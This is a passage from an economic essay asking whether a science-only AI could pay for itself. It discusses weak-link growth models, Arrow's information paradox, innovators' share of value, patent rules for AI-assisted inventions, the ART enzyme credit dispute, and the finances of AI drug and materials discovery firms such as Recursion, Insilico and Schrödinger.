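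The table is even more discouraging for a science-only AI. Five of the six tasks that pass involve teaching, advising, conferring with or writing for other people, and the sixth is standardizing doses and procedures. An AI that could reason perfectly but did not model people might be able to do only one of the 14 tasks by itself.

Whole tasks are a crude measure, though, because an AI can do part of a task. Investigating the cause of a disease requires patient samples and a lot of data analysis, and an AI can do the analysis without touching the samples. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of research use in the Claude chat product and 48.1% in Claude Code. Writing made up 32.0% in the chat product. Researchers hardly used Claude for the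 fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work.

Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), which covers 1,819 academic scientists. A filtered system could read and summarize a chemistry paper, but it would be worse at writing a grant application that has to persuade a committee.

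### Weak links and the testing bottleneck

Speeding up part of the research process helps only until another part holds it back. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that limit output "weak links". Their model, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), combines the amounts of different tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume it is less than one, so every task is essential.

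If σ is 0.5 and there are only two tasks, designing drugs and testing them, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

Suppose both tasks start at 100, which gives an output of 50. Increasing designs tenfold raises output to 91, and increasing them a hundredfold raises it to 99. Unless testing also improves, no number of designs can raise output above 100.

In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman makes the same point about time. If reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

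Scientists are already running into this limit. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data from 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In a 40-hour week, that would leave 33 hours for the old workload and increase research time by about a fifth. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent a lot of time checking AI output. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery.

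The size of the bottleneck depends on the field. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because software can check proofs easily, while other sciences need faster ways to test ideas. Anthropic's economists calculated how much AI might increase research output in statistics and computer science, which involve little physical work. In the scenarios reported in the Korean summary, output roughly doubles with AI's current abilities and rises as much as 15- or 16-fold if AI takes over every non-physical step. The economists present these as scenarios based on assumptions, not as forecasts.

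This pattern partly favors a science-only AI, because the subjects that can speed up most are also the most completely specified. But mathematics and theoretical computer science are a small part of research, and the medical advances that Hubinger and Amodei hope for depend on laboratory experiments and clinical trials. Some steps in a trial involve dealing with people. For example, *Agentic Economies* suggests that AI could find suitable patients by searching medical records, but somebody still has to persuade those patients to take part.

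Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use language models for coding, writing and general analysis, and specialized models for predictions and simulations in their own fields, with little overlap between the two. The scientists in the survey used specialized models about as much as coding assistants. A strict system that predicted how materials behave might therefore sell alongside general assistants.

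Weak links also limit how much an economy gains from automating other work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate on the tasks they already did. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that automating a wide range of tasks matters more than automating a few extremely well. But the calculation doesn't separate the effect of automation from that of research, because people had to invent the machines. In the model, new ideas lead to more automation, which produces more ideas.

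If automation continues as it has in the past, their model predicts that annual growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth eventually becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, partly because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes.

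Eliminating weak links sooner would help general assistants more than a science-only AI. A general assistant could take over the human-facing steps of research as it improved, but with a science-only AI, people would have to keep doing those steps or hand them to another system.

### Whether AI research is an exception

Research on AI itself might be worth far more than other research, because better AI could do more research. Erdil and Barnett think that if progress depended only on researchers' effort, this cycle would have about an even chance of sustaining itself. But researchers also need computing power to run experiments. Computing power for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests to Erdil and Barnett that the efficiency gains depend on computing power. If experiments and ideas were about as hard to substitute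 for each other as labor and capital are in US factories (an elasticity of 0.7), the cycle would stall before it made AI software 10 times as efficient.

Critics of the essay expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them would save money even if AI workers were expensive to run at first. Exceptional ability is also unusually valuable in research because one brilliant idea can make up for many failures, while a surgeon has to be reliable every time. AI companies know the work well, and few regulations require a person to do it.

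The critics also argue that growth is the wrong measure of strategic value. A government competing with a rival may care more about faster progress in chips, cybersecurity and weapons than about a larger economy, so a defense ministry might pay more for research AI than a growth estimate would justify. A science-only AI could help design the chips, but it could not predict the rival's actions.

Recent evidence favors the critics on timing. Erdil and Barnett wrote in 2025 that automating parts of research, including much of the programming, had brought only marginal benefits. In November 2026 the AI evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October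 2026* (2026) notes that much of its evidence, most of which Anthropic kept confidential, had several plausible interpretations. A doubling is much more than a marginal benefit, but it does not show that the cycle can sustain itself.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right, AI research will be one of the first jobs to be automated, but others will soon follow. A company that specialized in research AI would have only a few years before general systems could do everything its customers wanted.

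Erdil now expects faster progress than he used to. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he previously expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while Barnett expected 10 to 15 years. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He also saw around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

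Neither Erdil nor Barnett appears to have withdrawn the argument about the value of research, and Erdil's 20% is consistent with the essay's view that a runaway cycle is unlikely. Both have left Epoch AI. Erdil went on to co-found Mechanize, which Patel describes as dedicated to automating all work, so he now has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### What a seller of research AI could earn

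Even a small share of research spending could support a large company. If a developer earned 5% of US private R&D spending, its revenue would be about $50 billion a year, or three-quarters of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue. At 1%, it would earn $10 billion. A science-only AI could get only part of this R&D spending, which also covers laboratory work, equipment and the human-facing tasks in the medical scientists' table.

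At present wages, the market for replacing labor in general is about 20 times the market for replacing research labor, and a company with a general assistant could sell to both. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn more by automating ordinary office work than by building models that can assist only with research, even if those models worked at the level of a Nobel laureate.

An extra dollar of research labor may be worth four times as much to the economy as an extra dollar of other labor, but a seller of research AI can't charge four times as much. A drug company will pay only up to what it expects the AI to add to its own profits, which don't include the spillovers to others.

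## Who captures the value of a discovery

Discoveries are harder to sell than ordinary products, which limits both what a drug company can earn from a cure and what it can pay its AI supplier.

### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose a science-only AI finds a cheaper way to make batteries, and its developer offers the method to a manufacturer. The manufacturer can't tell what the method is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it, the manufacturer can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now known as Arrow's information paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

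A patent helps because it lets the developer show the method and still forbid its use. But Arrow doubted that any amount of legal protection could turn information completely into property. Using a discovery reveals at least part of it, employees take what they know to new jobs, and the line between similar ideas is very hard to define. He gave the example of tests showing that a metal resists high heat. Whoever discovered this might charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason, but the result also encourages other inventors to test chemically related metals, and patent law can't make all of them pay for that information. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results are useful mainly as a starting point for more research.

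Arrow suggests that buyers who cannot inspect a discovery may offer the average value of similar past discoveries. That average would undervalue an unusually good discovery, and a new kind of AI would have no past discoveries on which buyers could base an offer.

Major inventions have a further disadvantage, even with a perfect patent. If a battery costs $100 to make and an invention cuts that to $80, the inventor can charge competing manufacturers a royalty of up to $20 per battery. The price stays at $100 and the inventor keeps the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $10, the inventor could charge $90, but might earn more by charging $70, because manufacturers would then sell many more batteries at $80. Customers would keep some of the gain. Arrow tentatively infers a bias against major inventions, the kind Hubinger hopes for.

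The buyer's existing business also affects the price. A company that already earns $1 billion a year from a treatment gains only $500 million a year from a replacement that earns $1.5 billion. It has no reason to pay for more than that difference unless it fears that a rival will buy the new drug.

### How much innovators keep on average

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology innovators keep across the US economy outside farming. Schumpeterian profits are what companies earn from innovation above the normal return on their investment. Rapid productivity growth should raise profits if innovators keep most of the value, and lower prices if they keep little. Using data from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus found that nearly all the gains went to customers. Innovators kept about 7% at first, but competition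 reduced that profit by about 20% a year, leaving them about 2.2% of the total value.

A simplified calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. If a is the share that innovators keep at first, d is the yearly rate at which they lose it and r is the discount rate, their share of a permanent gain is

a × r / (r + d)

With a discount rate of 9%, this gives 7% × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2%. If the profits never declined, the share would still be only 7%, so longer patents alone would not solve the problem.

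The 2.2% is an average over all kinds of progress, including improvements that nobody tried to sell, such as better management and published university research. A company that sets out to make money from a discovery should capture a larger share. The estimate also leaves out the normal return on investment, so innovators' total income was much higher than their Schumpeterian profits. But it also leaves out benefits that are not counted in economic output, such as longer lives, and including those would make the innovators' share smaller.

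One firm's research can help others that work on similar technology, but it can also take customers from firms that sell similar products. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, used data on individual US firms to compare these effects. To isolate the effects of research, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter firms' research spending regardless of how good their ideas are. They found that the help outweighed the harm, and that society's return on the research was at least twice the firm's own. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of society's return to the firm's had risen from about 3 to 4.

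A ratio of 4 would leave the firm with 25% of the return, over 10 times Nordhaus's figure. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate counts. Studies of firms' performance probably miss much of what customers gain from lower prices, and they count the income that pays back a firm's research as part of its return. Nordhaus counts customers' gains but excludes the normal return on investment.

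Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms produce lower social returns because they work more in technological niches. A narrow science-only AI might likewise lose less value to spillovers, but it would then offer less to a public sponsor.

### Four ways to charge for discoveries

A science-only developer could sell access to its system, share in the income from its customers' discoveries, own the resulting products or keep its discoveries secret.

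| Route | Who bears the risk | When payment comes | Human-facing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool access | Mostly the customer | Monthly or with each use | Sales, training and support |
| Milestones and royalties | Both | Some at signing, the rest over a decade or more for a drug | Negotiation, and regulation and sales by the partner |
| Owning the product | The developer | After launch, often more than a decade for a drug | Trials, regulation, pricing and sales |
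| Secrecy | The developer | Once it can use the discovery | Managing staff and selling the goods |

Selling access avoids Arrow's paradox because the customer makes the discovery, so the developer never has to describe it to a buyer. Arrow compares research contracts to professional services, where the customer pays for the supplier's best judgment instead of a particular result. Anthropic's Claude Science, a research workbench that R&D World says combines more than 60 scientific databases and connectors, is a current tool for this market. The disadvantage is that if a customer spends $1 million on access and finds a billion-dollar drug, the developer still earns only the $1 million.

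Under a milestone agreement, a drug company pays some money at signing, more when the drug passes stages such as its first human trial or approval, and then a royalty on sales. The developer shares in a success, but only about one in 10 drugs that enter human trials wins approval, usually after several years. At a discount rate of 10%, a one-in-10 chance of receiving $100 million in 10 years is worth about $4 million today. The partner might also abandon the drug because its strategy has changed, even if the science is sound.

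A developer earns the most from a successful product by owning it, but then it also has to pay for the failures. Arrow points out that a large corporation can insure itself by running many projects, each small compared with its income. A new science-only developer would need investors to bear that risk. It would also have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and persuade insurers to pay.

Clinical trial and regulatory work still needs people, even with general assistants. R&D World reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, told customers not to let Claude write clinical trials and deal directly with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on its own. A science-only AI is therefore at less of a disadvantage in this work than a list of human-facing tasks suggests, at least for now.

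Secrecy suits a manufacturing process better than a product that rivals can buy and take apart. To profit from a secret process, the developer needs a factory or another way to exploit it, and Arrow notes that the discoverer may not be the company best able to use it. Secrecy also gives no protection if somebody else makes the same discovery, which becomes more likely as AI makes searches cheaper.

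### Following $100 billion to the AI supplier

Suppose a science-only AI helps a drug company find a treatment worth $100 billion to society. If the company keeps 2.2% of that value, the average share Nordhaus estimated, it gets $2.2 billion. If the AI's developer has negotiated a tenth of the company's share, it receives $220 million.

The tenth is an assumption and may be too high, because a drug company that could have used a general assistant will pay only for the extra value the science-only AI provides.

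A developer that had spent $1 billion on training would need five such discoveries to recover the money, and those five would be worth $500 billion to the world. If each payment arrived 10 years after the discovery, a 10% discount rate would reduce each payment's value to $85 million, and the developer would need 12 discoveries. If the drug company instead kept 25% of the social value, the developer's tenth would be $2.5 billion, and one discovery would almost pay for the training even after a 10-year wait.

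Nordhaus's estimate is a less direct limit on fees for tool access, because it concerns profits, which are what a company has left after paying its suppliers. If the drug company spends $300 million on the project and 5% of that on AI, the developer receives $15 million within a few years, even if the drug fails. A one-in-10 chance of the delayed $220 million is worth about $8.5 million. Under these assumptions, the developer would do better to sell access, although its income would then depend on the size of research budgets instead of the value of its discoveries.

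### Patents on inventions made with AI

Under US patent law, only a human can be an inventor. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) replaced guidance from February 2024 and applies the same legal standard to every invention, whether or not the inventor used AI. The earlier guidance used the test for joint inventors to judge whether a person had contributed enough to an invention made with AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, that test now applies only between people, because an AI cannot be a joint inventor.

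Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, attribute the revision to a change of administration, not a change in the law, and say the office is encouraging examiners to be more favorable to applicants. US law still requires a person to have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working thing. Mondaq's *USPTO publishes new inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* advises applicants to make sure at least one person conceived each element they claim. If an AI designed a molecule and its user merely accepted the result, a rival could argue in court that the patent has no valid inventor.

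European rules are similar but seem easier to satisfy. In 2021 the European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal rejected applications that named the AI system DABUS as the inventor, because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. The board saw nothing to stop an AI's user or owner from claiming to be the inventor, and the office does not check whether applicants have named the right person. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let DABUS's creator, Stephen Thaler, name himself as inventor while stating that he had prompted the AI to produce the invention. Applicants who also want a US patent still have to follow the US rule. Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) notes that a US application cannot name an AI as inventor even if it builds on a foreign application that does.

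Patent rules on inventorship let a science-only AI's customers patent what they find with it, as long as they contribute enough to the invention themselves. The rules give the AI's developer no share. The rights first belong to the human inventors and usually pass to their employer, so the developer has to secure any royalty by contract.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (Anthropic, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 Claude agents searched DNA data for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 enzymes that write DNA from RNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports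 on 20.

The system Anthropic chose to announce, which it named ART, combines one of these enzymes with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, in a layout that resembles CRISPR's. Scientists already knew about the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had not published its work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts, that its molecular biology team cannot see them,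 and that it knew of no earlier published work on ART. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggests.

Anthropic's technical report gives him some support on that last point. According to the report, the initial search ran without human intervention, but the authors directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Nobody has yet publicly compared the Copenhagen team's evidence with Anthropic's, so it remains unclear who noticed the pattern first.

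The dispute has little bearing on who could make money from ART, because nobody knows what ART does. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company cannot patent a natural stretch of DNA just for isolating it. A valuable patent would probably have to cover a use, such as a method of editing genes, which somebody would first have to find. Some biologists made a similar point about scientific credit. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

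Bot Mutiny reports that the search used about 216 million tokens. At $10 per million tokens, repeating it would cost about $2,200, although interpreting the results would still take experts. A company could not expect to profit for long from keeping such a pattern secret.

Mestre said he would stop using Claude. His complaint reverses Arrow's paradox, since a customer has to reveal unpublished ideas to get help with them and may fear that the supplier will use them. A science-only developer that sold access to its tools and also owned products would face the same suspicion, so trying to profit directly from discoveries could drive away customers.

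### Industries that keep more than the average

Some companies can keep much more of a discovery's value than the average. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 US industrial research laboratories. In most industries, laboratories relied more on secrecy and reaching the market first than on patents, but drug companies considered patents unusually effective. A patent on a molecule is hard to get around because a slightly different molecule may not work and needs its own trials.

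Chip manufacturers can rely on lead time and scale to profit from their discoveries. A rival that knew how the most advanced factory worked would still need years and billions of dollars to build one, and by then the leader might have moved on to more advanced chips.

Even strong patents may leave most of the value with other people. In *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?* (2006), Tomas Philipson and Anupam Jena estimated that the makers of early HIV drugs kept about 5% of the drugs' value to society. That share is more than twice Nordhaus's average, but it is still small because patients valued the extra years of life far above what the companies could charge. In the $100 billion example, 5% would give the AI's developer $500 million before allowing for delay, so it would need two discoveries instead of five to pay for training.

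Drug and chip companies can keep more of a discovery's value because they hold the patents, run the factories and know the regulators. AI suppliers mostly lack these advantages, so they can demand a larger share only if their customers cannot get similar help elsewhere. If a science-only AI were the only system able to predict a drug's side effects, its supplier could charge a great deal for that ability until a general assistant could do the same.

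## How drug and materials discovery companies have fared

Companies that use AI to find drugs and materials already depend on how much of a discovery's value they can collect, so their finances are the closest existing test of whether a science-only AI could pay for itself. Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug discovery companies this decade, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026).

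By late November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved an AI-discovered drug, according to the tracking website *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026). The term "AI-discovered" has no agreed meaning. It can mean that AI chose the protein the drug acts on (its target), designed the molecule, or did both.

A new drug has to pass three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests its safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that it works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

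### What partners pay Recursion and Isomorphic Labs

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, photographs cells after changing their genes and trains AI to find patterns that might lead to a treatment. It works for large drug companies and develops its own drugs. In November 2024 it took over a British rival, Exscientia, in an all-stock deal worth $688 million, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Exscientia had helped put the first AI-designed drug, DSP-1181, into a human trial in 2020, but that project ended two years later.

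For 2025, Recursion (2026) reported revenue of $74.7 million and a net loss of $644.8 million. Nearly all the revenue came from partners, and the direct cost of earning it was $71.0 million. That left less than $4 million toward the $652 million Recursion spent on its own research and administration. In August, Recursion (2026) reported that revenue fell to $14.1 million in the first half of 2026, below its direct cost of $24.0 million.

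Income from partners is uneven because they pay when a project reaches a milestone, so one poor half-year is weak evidence of a company's prospects. But Recursion's accumulated losses reached $2.3 billion by June, even after it had earned more than $500 million in upfront and milestone payments.

Some of those payments were for information. Roche and its subsidiary Genentech paid $30 million for each of two maps showing what happens in a type of brain cell when individual genes stop working. A company with a science-only AI could sell similar information without waiting for a drug to win approval. Drug projects could earn more, but the money comes slowly. Sanofi could pay Recursion up to $343 million in milestone payments for each drug, plus royalties, but the fifth milestone payment of their partnership, in February 2026, was only $4 million.

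Recursion's own drugs have had mixed results. In May 2025 it dropped three, including REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Santoro (2026), in an essay for the economics site ProMarket, writes that early signs of a benefit had not lasted.

Recursion's most advanced drug is now REC-4881, for an inherited disease that causes many bowel polyps. After 12 weeks of treatment, the median reduction in polyps was 43%, but that figure comes from only 12 patients and the trial had no control group. The FDA has agreed to the design of a phase 3 trial, which should start in the second half of 2027 (Griffith, *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*, 2026). Recursion still depends on investors' money. It raised another $200 million in October and expects its cash to last into 2029 (The Biotech Times, *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and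 cancer trial updates*, 2026).

Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet founded in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into a drug business, has raised much more money but has fewer results from patients. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if it met milestones, so less than 3% of the potential total was guaranteed. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026. Dogum (2026), in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, puts Isomorphic's fundraising for the year at $5 billion.

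Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, first expected human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. By late November, the company had not given any of its molecules to a patient. Its investors are therefore betting on the technology and on Alphabet's support, which is partly an internal subsidy.

### BenevolentAI and Insilico Medicine

BenevolentAI, a London company, used AI to search scientific papers and biological data for links between genes and diseases. In February 2020 its researchers suggested in *The Lancet* that baricitinib, an arthritis drug sold by Eli Lilly, might treat COVID-19. Trials supported the idea, and the FDA approved that use in 2022. The AI had helped find a useful treatment, but Lilly already had the drug and made the sales.

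BenevolentAI then tested a drug of its own, an eczema treatment called BEN-2293. In April 2023, the company announced that the drug was safe but did not relieve itching or inflammation in a 28-day trial with 91 adults. The company cut 180 jobs. Its 2022 revenue, mostly from a partnership with AstraZeneca, was only about £10 million, far too little to pay for another attempt on that scale. In 2025, it left the Amsterdam stock exchange and merged into a private company.

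Insilico Medicine has done better. AI chose both the target and the molecule for its leading drug, rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs. According to Santoro, Insilico reports that it took about 18 months and $2.6 million to go from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety tests, which traditionally takes four to six years.

The phase 2 trial of rentosertib had 71 patients in four groups of about 18. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by an average of 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fallen by 20.3 milliliters on a placebo. These results are encouraging, but the groups were very small. A phase 3 trial with about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers began in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the trial's main results.

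Insilico raised HK$2.28 billion (about $290 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in December 2025. It expected revenue of $102.5 million to $106.5 million for the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. It tries to find partners for its drugs early. For example, it licensed one anti-inflammatory drug for up to $66 million before the drug had been tested in people.

Insilico's growth shows that drug companies will pay for AI-designed molecules before the final trials. The sums are still tiny compared with the market for general assistants. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in as much revenue in about 14 hours as Insilico did in half a year.

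### Schrödinger and zasocitinib

Nimbus, a drug company that the software maker Schrödinger co-founded and kept a stake in, received the largest payment yet for a drug from this field. The drug, zasocitinib, is a psoriasis pill that blocks an immune protein called TYK2. Schrödinger sells software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Nimbus found zasocitinib by combining this kind of simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds.

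In early 2023 Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought zasocitinib from Nimbus for $4 billion, plus up to $2 billion more if sales are high enough. Schrödinger received about $147 million of the initial payment, or less than 4%, because it was a shareholder in Nimbus. A supplier that had only licensed its software to Nimbus would have had no claim to this money.

Zasocitinib has since done well in trials. In the two main ones, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. It also beat Sotyktu, a similar pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison reported in June, where 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

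The FDA should decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Some analysts predict annual sales of up to $5 billion if regulators also approve it for other diseases. Such forecasts can be unreliable. Bristol Myers Squibb expected Sotyktu to sell more than $1 billion a year, but three years after its launch it sold only $291 million.

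If the FDA approves zasocitinib, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, told PharmaVoice that this is "not the term I would use" for the compound, which his company identified in 2020. The target was already known, and much of the work was physical simulation. The label hardly matters when judging science-only AI, because neither the simulations nor the machine learning had to model anyone's mind.

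Schrödinger's software sales did not cover its costs in 2023 or 2024. In 2024, software brought in $180.4 million of its $207.5 million revenue, but it lost $187.1 million, partly because it was developing its own drugs. It made a profit of about $41 million in 2023 only because of the Nimbus payment. One of its cancer drugs shrank tumors in 22% of patients with a type of lymphoma, but in August 2025 the company stopped work on another after two treatment-related deaths. Three months later, it said it would stop running clinical trials on its own.

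### Success rates and the cost of trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), a study for the consulting firm BCG, counted trial results up to 2023. By then, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 had succeeded (88%), compared with about half of drugs in general. Four of the 10 that had completed phase 2 had succeeded, close to the usual rate.

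Four of the 10 drugs succeeded, but with so few drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A later count, presented at a 2026 cancer conference, found 117 drugs developed with AI that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 but only eight had completed phase 2, though not necessarily successfully.

A high success rate in phase 1 reduces costs less than it might seem to. If a drug passes the three phases with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the trials cost c₁, c₂ and c₃, the average cost of trials for each drug that passes all three is

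c₁ / (p₁p₂p₃) + c₂ / (p₂p₃) + c₃ / p₃

A higher phase 1 success rate lowers only the phase 1 spending per successful drug. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million for phase 1, $13 million for phase 2 and $20 million or far more for phase 3. If phase 3 costs $20 million, and half of drugs pass phase 1, 40% pass phase 2 and half pass phase 3, each success costs $145 million in trials. If AI raises the phase 1 rate to 85%, that cost falls by 11%, to about $129 million. If it instead raises the phase 2 rate by the same proportion, from 40% to 68%, the cost falls by 30%, to about $102 million.

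Failed drugs also waste the money spent on finding them. Insilico reports a cost of $2.6 million per candidate, and including this would raise the saving from better phase 1 results to only about 16%. The usual estimate of $2.6 billion per approved drug is much higher because it covers all laboratory work, the cost of capital and many larger trials.

Szalay, writing for the OECD, also concludes that reducing failure is generally the best way to save money, although running fewer experiments saves more in the earliest stages.

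Passing phase 1 brings a company little money, because it cannot sell the drug yet and a partner's largest payments usually depend on approval and sales. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a company could pass it with 10 drugs and still have no product if none of them were effective.

Much of the expense of later trials comes from organizing people. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that AI would probably help with statistics and regulatory documents but not with the "big stuff", such as negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients. Recursion, however, says that enrollment plans made with the help of an AI agent contributed to enrollment rates 1.3 to 1.6 times past benchmarks.

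### Why drugs failed

Some AI-discovered drugs failed because a prediction was wrong. Others ended because nobody wanted to keep paying.

| Drug | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Safe, but did not relieve eczema | Wrong idea about the disease |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | Missed its main goal in ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Wrong idea about the disease |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Two treatment-related deaths | Unsafe treatment |
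| EXS4318 (Exscientia) | Bristol Myers Squibb dropped it during a $1.5 billion cost-cutting program | Partner's budget |
| ABS-101 (Absci) | Lasted longer in the body than earlier rivals, but Absci would not fund more development | Lack of money |
| GB-0669 (Generate:Biomedicines) | The company paused its work on preventing COVID-19 | Changed market |

The last three show how a working AI can still fail to produce income. They would have faced the same risk if a science-only AI had designed them.

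The first two failures were at least partly the AI's, because it had helped choose the target, but a better model might not have avoided them. Santoro argues that AI is good at designing molecules because the rules of chemistry are well known and data is plentiful, whereas the causes of disease are known only in fragments. Derek Lowe, a journalist quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up the existing cell data enough for machine learning. If he is right, the developer of a science-only AI would have to pay for new experiments as well as training.

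A failed trial can also leave a company without funding. BenevolentAI had one leading drug, so a single bad result made it hard to continue. Verge switched from developing its own drugs to offering its AI to partners after its ALS drug failed. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) counts the failure of Verge's drug among the field's high-profile setbacks.

### GNoME and A-Lab

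Materials companies do not need clinical trials, but they have had more trouble than drug companies showing that their discoveries are new and useful. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts stable crystals. A crystal is stable if no other arrangement of the same elements, including a mixture of several compounds, has lower energy.

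GNoME generated candidate crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimated their energies. The researchers checked the most promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and retrained the network on the results. After several rounds they had 2.2 million new structures and listed about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

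A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make predicted materials without human help. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software trained on published papers suggested recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an AI interpreted X-ray measurements of the results. If a recipe failed, the system tried another.

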